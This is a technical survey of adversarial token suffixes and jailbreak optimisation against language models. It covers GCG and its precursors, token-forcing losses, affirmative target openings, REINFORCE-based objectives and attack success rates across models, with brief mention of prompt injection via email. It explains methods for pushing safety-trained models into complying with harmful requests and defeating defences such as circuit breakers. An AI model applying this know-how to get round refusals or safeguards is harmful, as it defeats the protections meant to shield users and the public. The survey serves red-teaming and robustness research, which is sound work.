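# Adversarial token sequences optimised towards a target response, and how their success rates vary across language models

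## Adversarial token sequences and the setting in which they are computed

An adversarial token sequence is a short run of text, often meaningless to a human reader, that a search algorithm has chosen to push a language model towards a particular response. The attacker adds it to an ordinary prompt. A model that would refuse a request may comply when about twenty of these tokens follow it. Researchers call the sequence a suffix when it comes at the end of the prompt, as it usually does, but *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also covers sequences at the front.

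Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known search algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They computed a few suffixes on small open models and then tried them on commercial ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of their harmful test requests and Anthropic's Claude 2 with 2.1%, counting a request if at least one suffix worked. The gap between these models, both now several generations old, raised a lasting question about how much such sequences exploit weaknesses that language models share rather than the peculiarities of one model.

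### Tokens, chat templates and refusal

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, each numbered in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. Zou and colleagues write this as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the $n$ tokens so far. For example, with a toy vocabulary of five tokens and the prompt "The sky is", the model might give "blue" a probability of 0.70, "grey" 0.20, "clear" 0.07, "the" 0.02 and "seven" 0.01. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the response ends. Every token in the prompt is used to compute these probabilities, so adding a few words about rain before "The sky is" could raise the probability of "grey" to 0.60. Attackers exploit the same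 dependence, but use far more computation to choose the words.

A conversation with a chatbot is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates*. The chat template turns messages into that sequence, wrapping each message in control tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural meaning and no linguistic one. They separate the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's messages and the model's own replies. The template usually adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

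Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different chat templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts instruction marks around user messages, while Zephyr-7B's labels each speaker's role. According to Hugging Face, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens. Any suffix is optimised within one particular template, so *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms, includes the system prompt and the template in the input when it defines the problem.

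A base model has only learned to continue text, mostly from the internet. It does not reliably follow instructions, and it reproduces the toxicity in its training data. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) describes the two usual remedies. Instruction tuning continues the training on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) steers the model towards responses that human annotators prefer. Refusal is one result of this training. After a harmful request and the marker for the assistant's turn, the model assigns a high probability to words that open a refusal and a low but nonzero probability to words that open a compliant answer. An attacker can therefore search for tokens that raise the probability of a chosen opening, called the target response, using a loss that falls as this probability rises to measure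 progress.

### What the attacker controls

A chatbot's users control only the content of their own messages. They cannot edit the system message, the control tokens or the model's earlier replies. Carlini and colleagues stress that this makes an attack much harder than in the closest earlier work, a 2023 attack by Jones and colleagues that let the attacker write the tokens immediately before the model's output. In a chat, the assistant marker always comes between the user's message and the response, so the attacker cannot control those tokens.

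The attacker may be someone other than the user. If an assistant reads email, for example, a stranger can plant an adversarial sequence in a message to hijack the assistant, an attack known as prompt injection. Research on refusal mostly concerns the simpler case in which the user wants the forbidden answer.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of ways around safety training, defines white-box attacks as those that assume access to a model's internals: its parameters (or weights), gradients, raw output scores, attention scores or hidden representations. The gradient is the most useful of these for token search. It gives, for each number in the input, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. The attacker computes it with one backward pass through the network, after the forward pass that produces the probabilities. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access.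 A black-box attacker can only send prompts and see outputs, as is normal for a customer using a commercial model over the internet.

Black-box attackers can get around this by computing the sequence on a different model whose weights they have. The model they optimise on is the source model, and the model they test the result on is the attacked model. The attack is a direct attack if the two are the same and a transfer attack if they differ. For example, suppose a researcher searches on open model A for a suffix that makes it begin its answer to a question about the weather with "Ahoy". Trying the suffix on A is a direct attack, and pasting it into a prompt for model B is a transfer attack. If the suffix also draws an "Ahoy" after questions about chess and cooking, it is a universal sequence, one meant to work on many different requests. Because the researcher pastes the suffix as text,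 B's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may cut it differently from A's. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes often still worked on other models.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which a judge counts the attack as a success, under a stated counting rule. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) consider many published comparisons between these rates unsound because judges and counting rules vary so much.

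Most people who run such attacks publicly are researchers. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for the work: to prepare for real adversaries, and to learn how a system behaves at its worst, whether or not anyone would ever attack it. Engineers might likewise test a self-driving car in situations that no attacker would stage. Ordinary test prompts measure how often a model refuses when nobody is trying very hard to get around its refusals. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) argues that developers of current systems need to know how many attacks still succeed, because adversaries who adapt to a model's refusals remain a credible threat even though naive single-prompt attacks increasingly fail as models improve.

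A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor, as searches over text were for a long time.

### From adversarial images to aligned chatbots

Research on adversarial examples began with images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term for images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. Many of these images also transferred, meaning that they caused errors in networks with a different number of layers or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same problem, which suggested that it was not specific to deep networks.

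Adversarial images are easy to compute because pixel values are nearly continuous. The attacker computes the gradient, changes thousands of pixels slightly in the direction it indicates, and repeats. Studies commonly limit the change to each pixel to 8 steps out of 255. Tokens are discrete, so text can't be changed in such small steps. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may badly mispredict the loss after one token is swapped for another.

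Exhaustive search is also infeasible. With a toy vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, there are 1,000^20, or 10^60, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even changing a single position in a given suffix allows 20 × 999 = 19,980 alternatives, and testing each requires a forward pass through the model. In *Position*, a critique of the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called discrete optimisation against language models "extremely inefficient and close to random search". They also noted that researchers had not solved robustness to small changes in images after a decade of work, although that problem is much easier to define.

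*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to estimate how replacing one character with another would change the loss. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place of the character present and a 0 everywhere else, and computes the gradient as though those entries could vary smoothly. Suppose the text has an "a" in some position, and the gradient there is 0.2 in the entry for "a" and 0.9 in the entry for "o". Replacing "a" with "o" should then raise the loss by about 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. One forward and one backward pass give such an estimate for every possible swap at every position, whereas exact testing would need a separate forward pass for each swap.

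Ebrahimi and colleagues used the method to make a classifier assign news stories to the wrong one of four topics. They succeeded on more than 90% of the stories by changing at most 10% of the characters, even when they required the classifier to be 90% confident in its mistake. The changes barely affected human readers' median accuracy, which fell from 87.49% to 85.71%. When they replaced whole words in film reviews and required each replacement to preserve the meaning of the sentence, they could build only 41 examples, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly.

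That condition no longer applies if the attacker adds words instead of replacing them. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short sequences to put before or after any input, averaging the loss over batches of examples so that one sequence would work on all of them. Putting three nonsensical words in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten cut it to 13%. Another sequence steered GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, into racist output whatever the user had written. A sequence computed on the version with 117 million parameters also worked on the one with 345 million.

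Even then, sequences transferred unevenly between models. Wallace and colleagues optimised sequences on one reading-comprehension model to force a fixed false answer, then tried them on a second model that represented words differently. For "why" questions, the forced answer appeared 31.6% of the time on the source model and 49.7% of the time on the second. For "who" questions, the rates were 48.3% and 4.2%. Both comparisons used the same pair of models, so the difference in transfer must depend on the sequence and what it was meant to achieve as well as on the models.

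This kind of search also has uses other than attacks. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used it to find out what language models already know. Its algorithm takes one position at a time, uses the gradient to shortlist tokens for it, runs the model on each candidate and keeps the best. With a handwritten prompt, BERT, a Google model, could tell positive from negative film reviews with 63.2% accuracy. The prompts found by the search look like gibberish, but they raised its accuracy to 82.3% without any change to its weights.

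In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two such methods on language models, including a chatbot with safety training. They used ARCA, the search by Jones and colleagues, and GBDA, which replaces the discrete choice of tokens with a continuous one during the search. The attacker could add 30 tokens and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. When the added tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on a chat version of LLaMA without safety training, and 8% on Vicuna, a related model with safety training. GBDA's success rates on the same models were 16%, 10% and 1%.

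The low figures for Vicuna could mean that its training had made it robust, or that the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with a guaranteed solution. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but when "The first name [" comes before "Barack", a closing bracket becomes likely. They searched huge numbers of contexts for rare continuations like this, recorded a context that produced each one, and then tested whether the attacks could find any context that did the same. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. When allowed ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Both attacks failed on most cases even though each had a known solution, so their failure against a model does not show that no solution exists.

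Carlini and colleagues also attacked chatbots that accept images. They adjusted the pixels to make the model begin its reply with chosen toxic words, and succeeded every time on every model they tried. This showed that safety training had not removed the behaviour. However, an image can put a model into internal states that no string of text would produce, so the result did not settle whether text could also elicit the toxic words. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed.

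In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published GCG, a modest extension of AutoPrompt that considers swaps at every position of the suffix at once. Run directly against Vicuna-7B, it obtained compliance with 99 of 100 harmful requests. GCG has since become the standard starting point, and *Claudini* counts more than 30 methods derived from it. In the same experiment, however, AutoPrompt, which dates from 2020, reached 95 out of 100, while GBDA reached only 4. A better search was therefore only part of what had changed since June. Zou and colleagues had also changed the target from a particular toxic phrase to a reply that only had to begin by agreeing to the request.

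## The target response and the loss function

A token search can improve only what it can measure, which in most attacks is the probability of the target response.

### From probabilities to a loss

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each factor assumes that the earlier target tokens have already appeared. For an input $x_{1:n}$ and a target of $H$ tokens, marked with a star, Zou and colleagues define

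$$p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

and take the negative logarithm as the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

*Claudini* calls this the token-forcing loss. Of the whole input, the search may change only the tokens of the suffix.

Suppose the target is "Ahoy, sailor", which a toy tokenizer splits into "Ahoy", a comma and "sailor". With the current suffix, the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that product, 2.41. If swapping one suffix token raises the probability of "Ahoy" to 0.6 and the other two stay the same, the product rises to 0.27 and the loss falls to 1.31. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to produce the target.

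The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token. In the first case "Ahoy" contributes 1.61, the comma 0.69 and "sailor" 0.11, so "Ahoy" has the most room for improvement. The logarithm also keeps the numbers manageable. Sixteen tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 0.000015 but a loss of 11.1. Many programs report the average loss per target token instead of the sum, which does not change how suffixes rank for a given target.

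This loss takes little compute to evaluate. The attacker already knows the target, so a single forward pass gives the probability of every token in it without generating a response.

### Exact strings and affirmative openings

Zou and colleagues used the loss both to make a model output a specific harmful string and to make it comply with a harmful request. For the first goal, they collected 500 strings of 3 to 44 tokens, with a mean of 16, and counted a success only if the model reproduced the string word for word. The adversarial tokens made up the whole user message. For the second, they collected 500 requests, added the tokens as a suffix, and counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. The target response in this case was only an affirmative opening of the form "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request.

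"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" tested two goals on 100 examples each: making the model output an exact string, and getting it to comply with a request. On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt nearly matched GCG on compliance but forced only 25% of the exact strings, against 88% for GCG. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of strings and 45% of requests, while GCG succeeded on 57% and 56%. AutoPrompt's weaker search thus mattered much less when the target was an affirmative opening.

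When the target is an exact string, the loss measures exactly what the attacker wants. The average loss on Vicuna was 0.1 for GCG, 0.5 for AutoPrompt and 2.9 for GBDA, which never produced a target string. Researchers still use exact strings to test search algorithms. In *Claudini*, the target is ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the only other input is a sequence of fifteen tokens. Random targets have no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so a low loss must come from good optimisation.

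A complete answer is a poor target for getting a request answered. Zou and colleagues point out that a request usually has many acceptable answers, and the model may assign a higher probability to others than to the one the attacker wrote. A complete answer also fits only one request. The attacker can instead target the opening "Sure, here is" followed by the request, which can be used for hundreds of requests and so makes it possible to optimise a universal sequence. The attacker then relies on the model to continue from this opening with an answer. Zou and colleagues describe the opening as switching the model into a "mode" in which it complies.

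People had already tried to produce this effect by hand, telling the model to start with "Sure, here's". With GPT-3.5, that instruction raised compliance only from 1.8% to 5.7%.

The target repeats the request to keep the response on topic. If the target were only "Sure", the search might find a suffix that has the same effect as "never mind, tell me a joke". The model would answer "Sure" and tell a joke, so the loss would be low. A target that also names the requested subject is improbable after such a suffix, so the loss would be high.

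### Low loss without success

The loss is summed over all target tokens, so it can be low even when one token is improbable. Suppose one suffix gives the four tokens of a target probabilities of 0.3, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, and another gives each of them 0.7. The first suffix has a loss of 1.23 and the second 1.43, so the search favours the first.

Experiments often use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. The first suffix gives the first target token a probability of 0.3. If "Sorry" has the remaining 0.7, the model opens with "Sorry", and the near certainty of the three later target tokens no longer matters, because those probabilities apply only when the response begins with the first target token. The second suffix gives each target token a probability of 0.7, so greedy decoding produces the whole target.

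If the model instead sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the loss would rank the two suffixes correctly, because the full target would appear 29% of the time with the first suffix and 24% with the second. With greedy decoding, the total loss guarantees success only if it is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The full target then has a probability above one half, so each of its tokens does too.

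Liao and Sun (2024) found this problem in real searches. In *AmpleGCG*, they report that suffixes that failed despite a low loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat had a much higher loss on the first target token than on the rest. GCG normally keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss. When they tried every candidate that the search had considered, the success rate on 30 requests rose from 20% to 77%. They counted a request as a success if any candidate worked, so the many extra attempts would raise the rate however the candidates were chosen. Even so, the result shows that the search had tested and discarded suffixes that worked.

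Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern in *Don't Say No* when they sampled 50 suffixes at every 25th step of a 500-step search. Neither the best suffix overall nor the best one at the last step had the lowest loss. They proposed giving the early target tokens more weight. In the toy example, doubling the weight of the first token reverses the ranking, with losses of 2.44 for the suffix that fails and 1.78 for the one that works. They also added a loss term that lowers the probability of stock refusal phrases, reasoning that refusals are easier to specify than harmful answers because they vary much less.

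A more drastic remedy is to optimise the adversarial sequence towards the target's first token alone, then towards the full target. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The success rate on test requests doubled from 19.5% to 39.0%, with the same total of 500 search steps.

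The search for a universal sequence usually averages the loss over several requests. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) points out that a request's loss can stay above zero after the attack on it has succeeded. The search may then lower the average by making an already successful opening more likely, without any progress on the requests that fail. *Snare* (2026) reports an extreme case with TrapSuffix, a defence trained into the model. Extending GCG from 1,000 to 4,000 steps gradually lowered the average loss, but the success rate stayed at 0.0%.

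The loss is more reliable for comparing algorithms than for choosing a suffix. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, ranked 14 search algorithms by the loss they reached and by the harmfulness of the responses they obtained. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

### Objections to a fixed target

Better weighting helps the model produce the target opening, but the opening is only a proxy for the desired answer. Suppose someone wants a weather forecast in pirate speech and chooses "Ahoy" as the target. The reply "Ahoy! I'm afraid I don't do accents, so here is the ordinary forecast" matches the target but isn't in pirate speech. "Arr, there be rain by noon" is what the person wanted, but it doesn't lower the loss because it doesn't start with "Ahoy".

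In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how often the first kind of failure occurs. They ran 800 GCG attacks with the standard opening on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and labelled the responses by hand. A response counted as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. By this standard, roughly 90% of the attacks on each model failed. Suffixes with a lower loss led to fewer outright refusals but more incomplete and evasive responses, so the failure rate stayed above 80%.

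To rule out a poor search as the cause, they wrote the standard opening into the model's response and let the model continue, which brings the loss to zero by construction. The outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher, because the models still often stopped short or strayed from the request. The problem lies in the target, so a better search could not solve it.

Attacks failed in different ways on different models. With 20-token suffixes, Llama 2 refused outright in 72% of attacks and Gemma 2 in only 4%, but 68% of Gemma 2's responses were off topic, sarcastic or otherwise useless to the attacker. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models to recover after beginning with the well-known opening. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) found another sign of empty compliance by compressing responses with gzip, a file-compression program.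 Repetitive text compresses well, and the degenerate responses tended to be among the most compressible.

A fixed target can also be needlessly hard to reach. Llama 3 usually begins its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so part of the optimisation towards "Sure, here is" goes into changing the model's style. When Zhu and colleagues shortened the target so that it began with "Here", the final loss fell and the success rate rose.

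They then chose openings separately for each model and request. They generated candidates with models that do not refuse, and favoured those that were already fairly likely under the attacked model and that it tended to continue into a full answer. With 20-token suffixes, the new openings raised GCG's success rate from 13% to 55% on Llama 3, from 11% to 42% on Gemma 2, and from 13% to 24% on Llama 2. They also made longer suffixes more useful. On Gemma 2, going from 20 to 40 tokens raised the rate from 42% to 51% with the new openings but left it at about 10% with the standard one.

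A search can also accept any of several openings by adding up their probabilities before taking the negative logarithm. If "Ahoy" has a probability of 0.3 and "Arr" 0.25, the loss is 0.60, compared with 1.20 for "Ahoy" alone. Including every response that fulfils the request would give the ideal loss, but there are far too many to list.

More recent evidence also suggests that the main problem is the target text. Ben-Tov and Sharif took an attack on Gemma 3 12B, changed one part at a time, and tested each suffix on 100 new requests. Alternative loss functions did not consistently help. Replacing the usual affirmative target with a response from a jailbroken copy of the same model raised the median success rate by a factor of more than 1.5. They concluded that the usual target is "itself a bottleneck". This target may also limit how well suffixes transfer to other models.

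### Rewarding the response instead of the opening

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, gave up the fixed target. They describe an attack on Gemma 1.1 7B in which GCG raised the probability of the chosen opening above 60%, only for the model to finish with a harmless answer. Their objective is instead the average score that a judge would give to the model's responses:

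$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\left[R(y)\right]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt with its suffix, $y$ is a response drawn from the model, and $R(y)$ is the judge's score between 0 and 1. If $R(y)$ is the true probability that $y$ is harmful, this average is the probability that the model gives a harmful response to $\tilde{x}$.

The attack can't compute the average over all possible responses, so it estimates it from a few. It uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992 that makes high-scoring samples more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each response's weight is its score minus the average score of the others. Suppose a judge scores three forecasts on their use of pirate speech and gives them 1, 0 and 0. The first gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, and the other two each get 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The search then looks for suffix tokens that make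 the first forecast more likely and the others less likely, regardless of their exact wording. The token-forcing loss is the special case with a single response, which is always the target, and a score fixed at 1.

At the start of an attack, a model that reliably refuses yields no good samples to learn from. Geisler and colleagues therefore use up to four responses at each step. One starts from the usual affirmative opening, one is a random sample, one comes from greedy decoding, and the last is the best harmful response found so far, once there is one. On Llama 3 8B, adding only a random sample to the usual opening left the success rate at about 35%. Also adding the best harmful response raised it to 56%, and using all four raised it to 73%.

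The main test used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. For each request, a judge based on Llama 2 13B assessed one greedy response of up to 512 tokens. Geisler and colleagues changed only GCG's objective.

| Attacked model | ASR with fixed opening | ASR with REINFORCE objective |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
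| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts harmful responses as the model forms them. Here the success rate rose from 2% to 23%. The 50% success rate in the paper's abstract covers only requests for which an attack on the undefended model had already succeeded, and the search started from those successful responses.

A better opening accounts for much of the gain on the undefended Llama 3 8B. With openings chosen by the method of Zhu and colleagues, the ordinary loss reached a 70% success rate, close to the 73% of the REINFORCE objective with the standard opening. Using the new openings with REINFORCE raised the rate to 81%. Against circuit breakers, the new openings achieved 14% with the ordinary loss and 48% with REINFORCE. Learning from responses therefore added most against this defence, which blocked nearly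 every attack with a fixed opening.

The new objective requires more computation. An ordinary GCG step on Llama 3 took about 1.3 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. A step with the new objective took between 2.6 seconds for short, harmless responses and 13.2 seconds for long, harmful ones. Most of the longer time went on scoring 512 candidate suffixes against responses of 128 tokens. In a comparison on two models, a step required on average 9.4 times as much computation as an ordinary GCG step. For the same running time, the new objective still gave a higher success rate over most of the range tested on Llama 3, because ordinary GCG gained little from its extra steps.

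The attack also depends on its judge. For GCG, the same judge guided the search and scored the final result, so some apparent successes may exploit that judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues also tested the objective with a different search method, projected gradient descent, using one judge during the search and another for the evaluation. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the success rate was 96% according to the judge that guided the search and 70% according to the other judge on responses of the same length. With the fixed opening, the rates were 66% and 58%. The objective therefore improved the success rate by 30 percentage points according to the first judge, but by only 12 according to the second.

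## Greedy coordinate gradient, step by step

Greedy coordinate gradient searches for tokens that improve whichever objective the attacker has chosen, changing one token at a time. A coordinate is one position in the suffix. The search uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for each position. It is called greedy because it moves to the best replacement it has tested without planning further ahead.

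The attacker supplies the prompt, the loss and a starting suffix, which is often a row of exclamation marks. The attacker also sets how many replacements to shortlist at each position ($k$), how many new suffixes to test in each step ($B$), and how many steps to run ($T$). The output is a suffix with the same number of tokens as the starting one. The request and the model's weights don't change.

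### One iteration

Each step begins by writing every token of the current suffix as a one-hot vector, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. A language model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers stored as one row of a table. The model normally looks up the row, which has no gradient. But multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same row and does have a gradient, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins explain in *ADAPT* (2026). They use this kind of search for a harmless purpose, finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model.

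One forward pass and one backward pass then give the gradient of the loss for every position. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, derive what each entry means. If $e_i$ is the embedding now at position $i$ and $e_v$ is the embedding of some other token $v$, the entry for $v$ is

$$g_{v,i} = (\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L})^\top e_v.$$

The software therefore needs only one embedding gradient per position, and multiplying it by every row of the table scores the whole vocabulary. Replacing the current token $c$ with $v$ should change the loss by about

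$$(e_v - e_c)^\top \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L} = g_{v,i} - g_{c,i}.$$

This is the same estimate as in *HotFlip*, except that the attacker now wants the loss to fall.

At each position, GCG shortlists the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries. It can ignore $g_{c,i}$ here because that term is the same for every candidate at the position. It then draws $B$ swaps at random, choosing a position first and then a token from that position's shortlist. Each swap produces a suffix that differs from the current one in a single token. GCG runs the model on all $B$ suffixes to compute their true losses, then uses the one with the lowest loss as the current suffix for the next step.

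In the algorithm that Zou and colleagues published, each step replaces the current suffix with the new suffix that has the lowest loss, even if the current one is better. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next. *GPT, But Backwards*, a 2025 paper on recovering the input that led to a model's output, uses a stricter version that accepts a swap only if it lowers the loss.

### A toy case with two-dimensional embeddings

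Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show why GCG tests its candidates. Suppose the suffix is the single token "the", with its embedding at (0, 0), and the loss for a token at $(u, v)$ is

$$(u-1)^2 + (v-1)^2.$$

The current loss is 2. The ideal embedding would be (1, 1), but no token has that embedding. At (0, 0) the gradient is (−2, −2), so a small increase in either coordinate would lower the loss. The vocabulary contains three possible replacements.

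| Candidate | Embedding | Predicted change | True loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gull" | (3, 0) | −6 | 5 | +3 |
| "ship" | (1, 0.5) | −3 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| "rope" | (0.5, 0) | −1 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The predicted change in loss for "gull" is −2 × 3 − 2 × 0 = −6, the best of the three, yet "gull" is the only candidate that makes the loss worse. A change of −6 is impossible, since it would bring the loss to −4 and a sum of squares can't be negative.

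The error comes from extending the slope at (0, 0) in a straight line when the loss actually curves upwards. For this loss, the true change equals the predicted change plus the squared length of the step, which adds 9 for "gull", 1.25 for "ship" and 0.25 for "rope". Swapping one token for another can be a long step, and the attacker cannot shorten it.

With $k = 2$, GCG would shortlist "gull" and "ship", compute the true loss for both and choose "ship". If it tested only "gull", it would choose that token and the loss would rise to 5. GCG uses the gradient to select which tokens to test, then chooses the tested token with the lowest true loss.

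Xu and colleagues describe the same weakness in real vocabularies. The score depends on both the direction and the length of a step, so a token can rank highly just because its embedding is far away. Their attack filters candidates by direction first. In the toy case, the cosine between the step and the direction of steepest descent is 0.95 for "ship" and 0.71 for each of the others, so this filter would rank "ship" first.

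### How much the gradient contributes

Cardoso and colleagues tested the ranking on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They took prompts from recorded searches, sampled swaps from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens and noted which swaps improved the objective. A token near the top of this shortlist was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, although the biggest gains did cluster near the top. When they drew tokens from the entire vocabulary, well-ranked tokens produced more improvements than badly ranked ones.

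The gradient thus seems useful for narrowing the vocabulary to a shortlist, but poor at ranking the tokens on it. It also ranked some helpful tokens low, mostly punctuation and formatting. These searches maximised a feature's activation rather than the probability of a target response, so the exact pattern may differ in attacks.

An attack experiment in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It replaced the true gradient with a rough prediction from a linear formula, fitted to the model's internal state halfway through a forward pass, so no backward pass was needed. The rest of GCG stayed the same, including the exact test of each candidate. On 320 HarmBench requests, the success rates with predicted and exact gradients respectively were 50.9% and 49.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4% and 17.2% for Llama-2-7B, and 4.4%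 and 5.0% for Qwen3-4B. All the differences are within the margin of error.

The rates are low partly because the searches were short, with ten-token suffixes and 25 steps. Suffixes of random tokens, with no search, succeeded on 5.9% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama-2-7B, so the search helped. Measuring how much of this was due to the gradient would require a version that draws its candidates at random but still tests them exactly, and Ciosek and colleagues point out that their random baseline is not such a version.

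### The difference from AutoPrompt

Shin and colleagues' AutoPrompt tests replacements at a single position chosen in advance, whereas GCG draws its batch from the shortlists for all positions.

Suppose a suffix has two tokens. The best swap at the first position would lower the loss by 0.1, and the best at the second by 0.8. If AutoPrompt has picked the first position, it can gain at most 0.1 in this step, however many candidates it tests. GCG tests some swaps at each position and may find the larger gain with the same number of forward passes. However, it searches each position less thoroughly, because a batch of 512 spread over 20 positions leaves about 26 tests for each.

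Zou and colleagues call searching all positions instead of one a "seemingly minor change" and report that it had a surprisingly large effect. They ran both GCG and AutoPrompt with 20 tokens, the top 256 replacements per position, 512 candidates per step and 500 steps. These settings may have favoured GCG. If AutoPrompt drew its 512 candidates from the 256 replacements for a single position, at least half of its tests were repeats. GCG chose from 20 × 256 = 5,120 different swaps and would have repeated few. Some of its advantage could therefore come from testing more distinct suffixes per step, although that is also a benefit of searching all positions.

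### What a search costs

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, a 20-token suffix has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single swaps. At each step, GCG shortlists 5,120 of these and tests 512 chosen at random, or 0.08% of the total. The best swap on the shortlist therefore has about a one-in-ten chance of being tested.

Over 500 steps, the search evaluates 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates. It also needs 500 forward and backward passes for the gradients, which add little computation. Testing every possible swap exactly would take 640,000 evaluations for a single step, 2.5 times as many as GCG's whole run.

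The time per step depends on the model and the hardware. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 4.8 seconds per step on Vicuna-7B and 9.2 seconds on Llama-2-7B-Chat when attacking requests with one A100, an older graphics processor. At that speed, 500 steps take 40 minutes on Vicuna and 77 minutes on Llama 2. Most of that time is spent evaluating the 512 candidates, even though the processor handles many of them in parallel. Storing the model's computations for the tokens before the suffix can save some time, because they are the same for every candidate.

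Harder cases take much longer. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports an average of 12 hours on an A100 per sequence. Its experiments included models with extra safety training and models trained on adversarial examples, for which the search needed longer suffixes and more steps. The searches for hidden inputs in *GPT, But Backwards* used 700 steps with 700 candidates per step, or about 490,700 forward passes.

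Optimising a universal sequence takes more compute, since every candidate has to be scored on several requests. With 25 requests, the 256,000 candidates would require up to 6.4 million forward passes. Zou and colleagues reduce this by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix succeeds on all the earlier ones. They found that this also gave better suffixes than optimising for all the requests from the start. At each step, they limit the size of each active request's gradient so that no single request can dominate, then add up the gradients to build the shortlists. They then choose the candidate with the lowest total loss across the active requests. The sums can also include several models, which is how they made the suffixes for their transfer attacks.

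### Direct attacks in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had given more thorough safety training. Both models are now several generations old. For the exact strings and the single requests, they ran a separate search for each of 100 examples. For the universal setting, they optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones.

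| Source and attacked model | Algorithm | Exact strings | Single requests | Universal, 25 training requests | Universal, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
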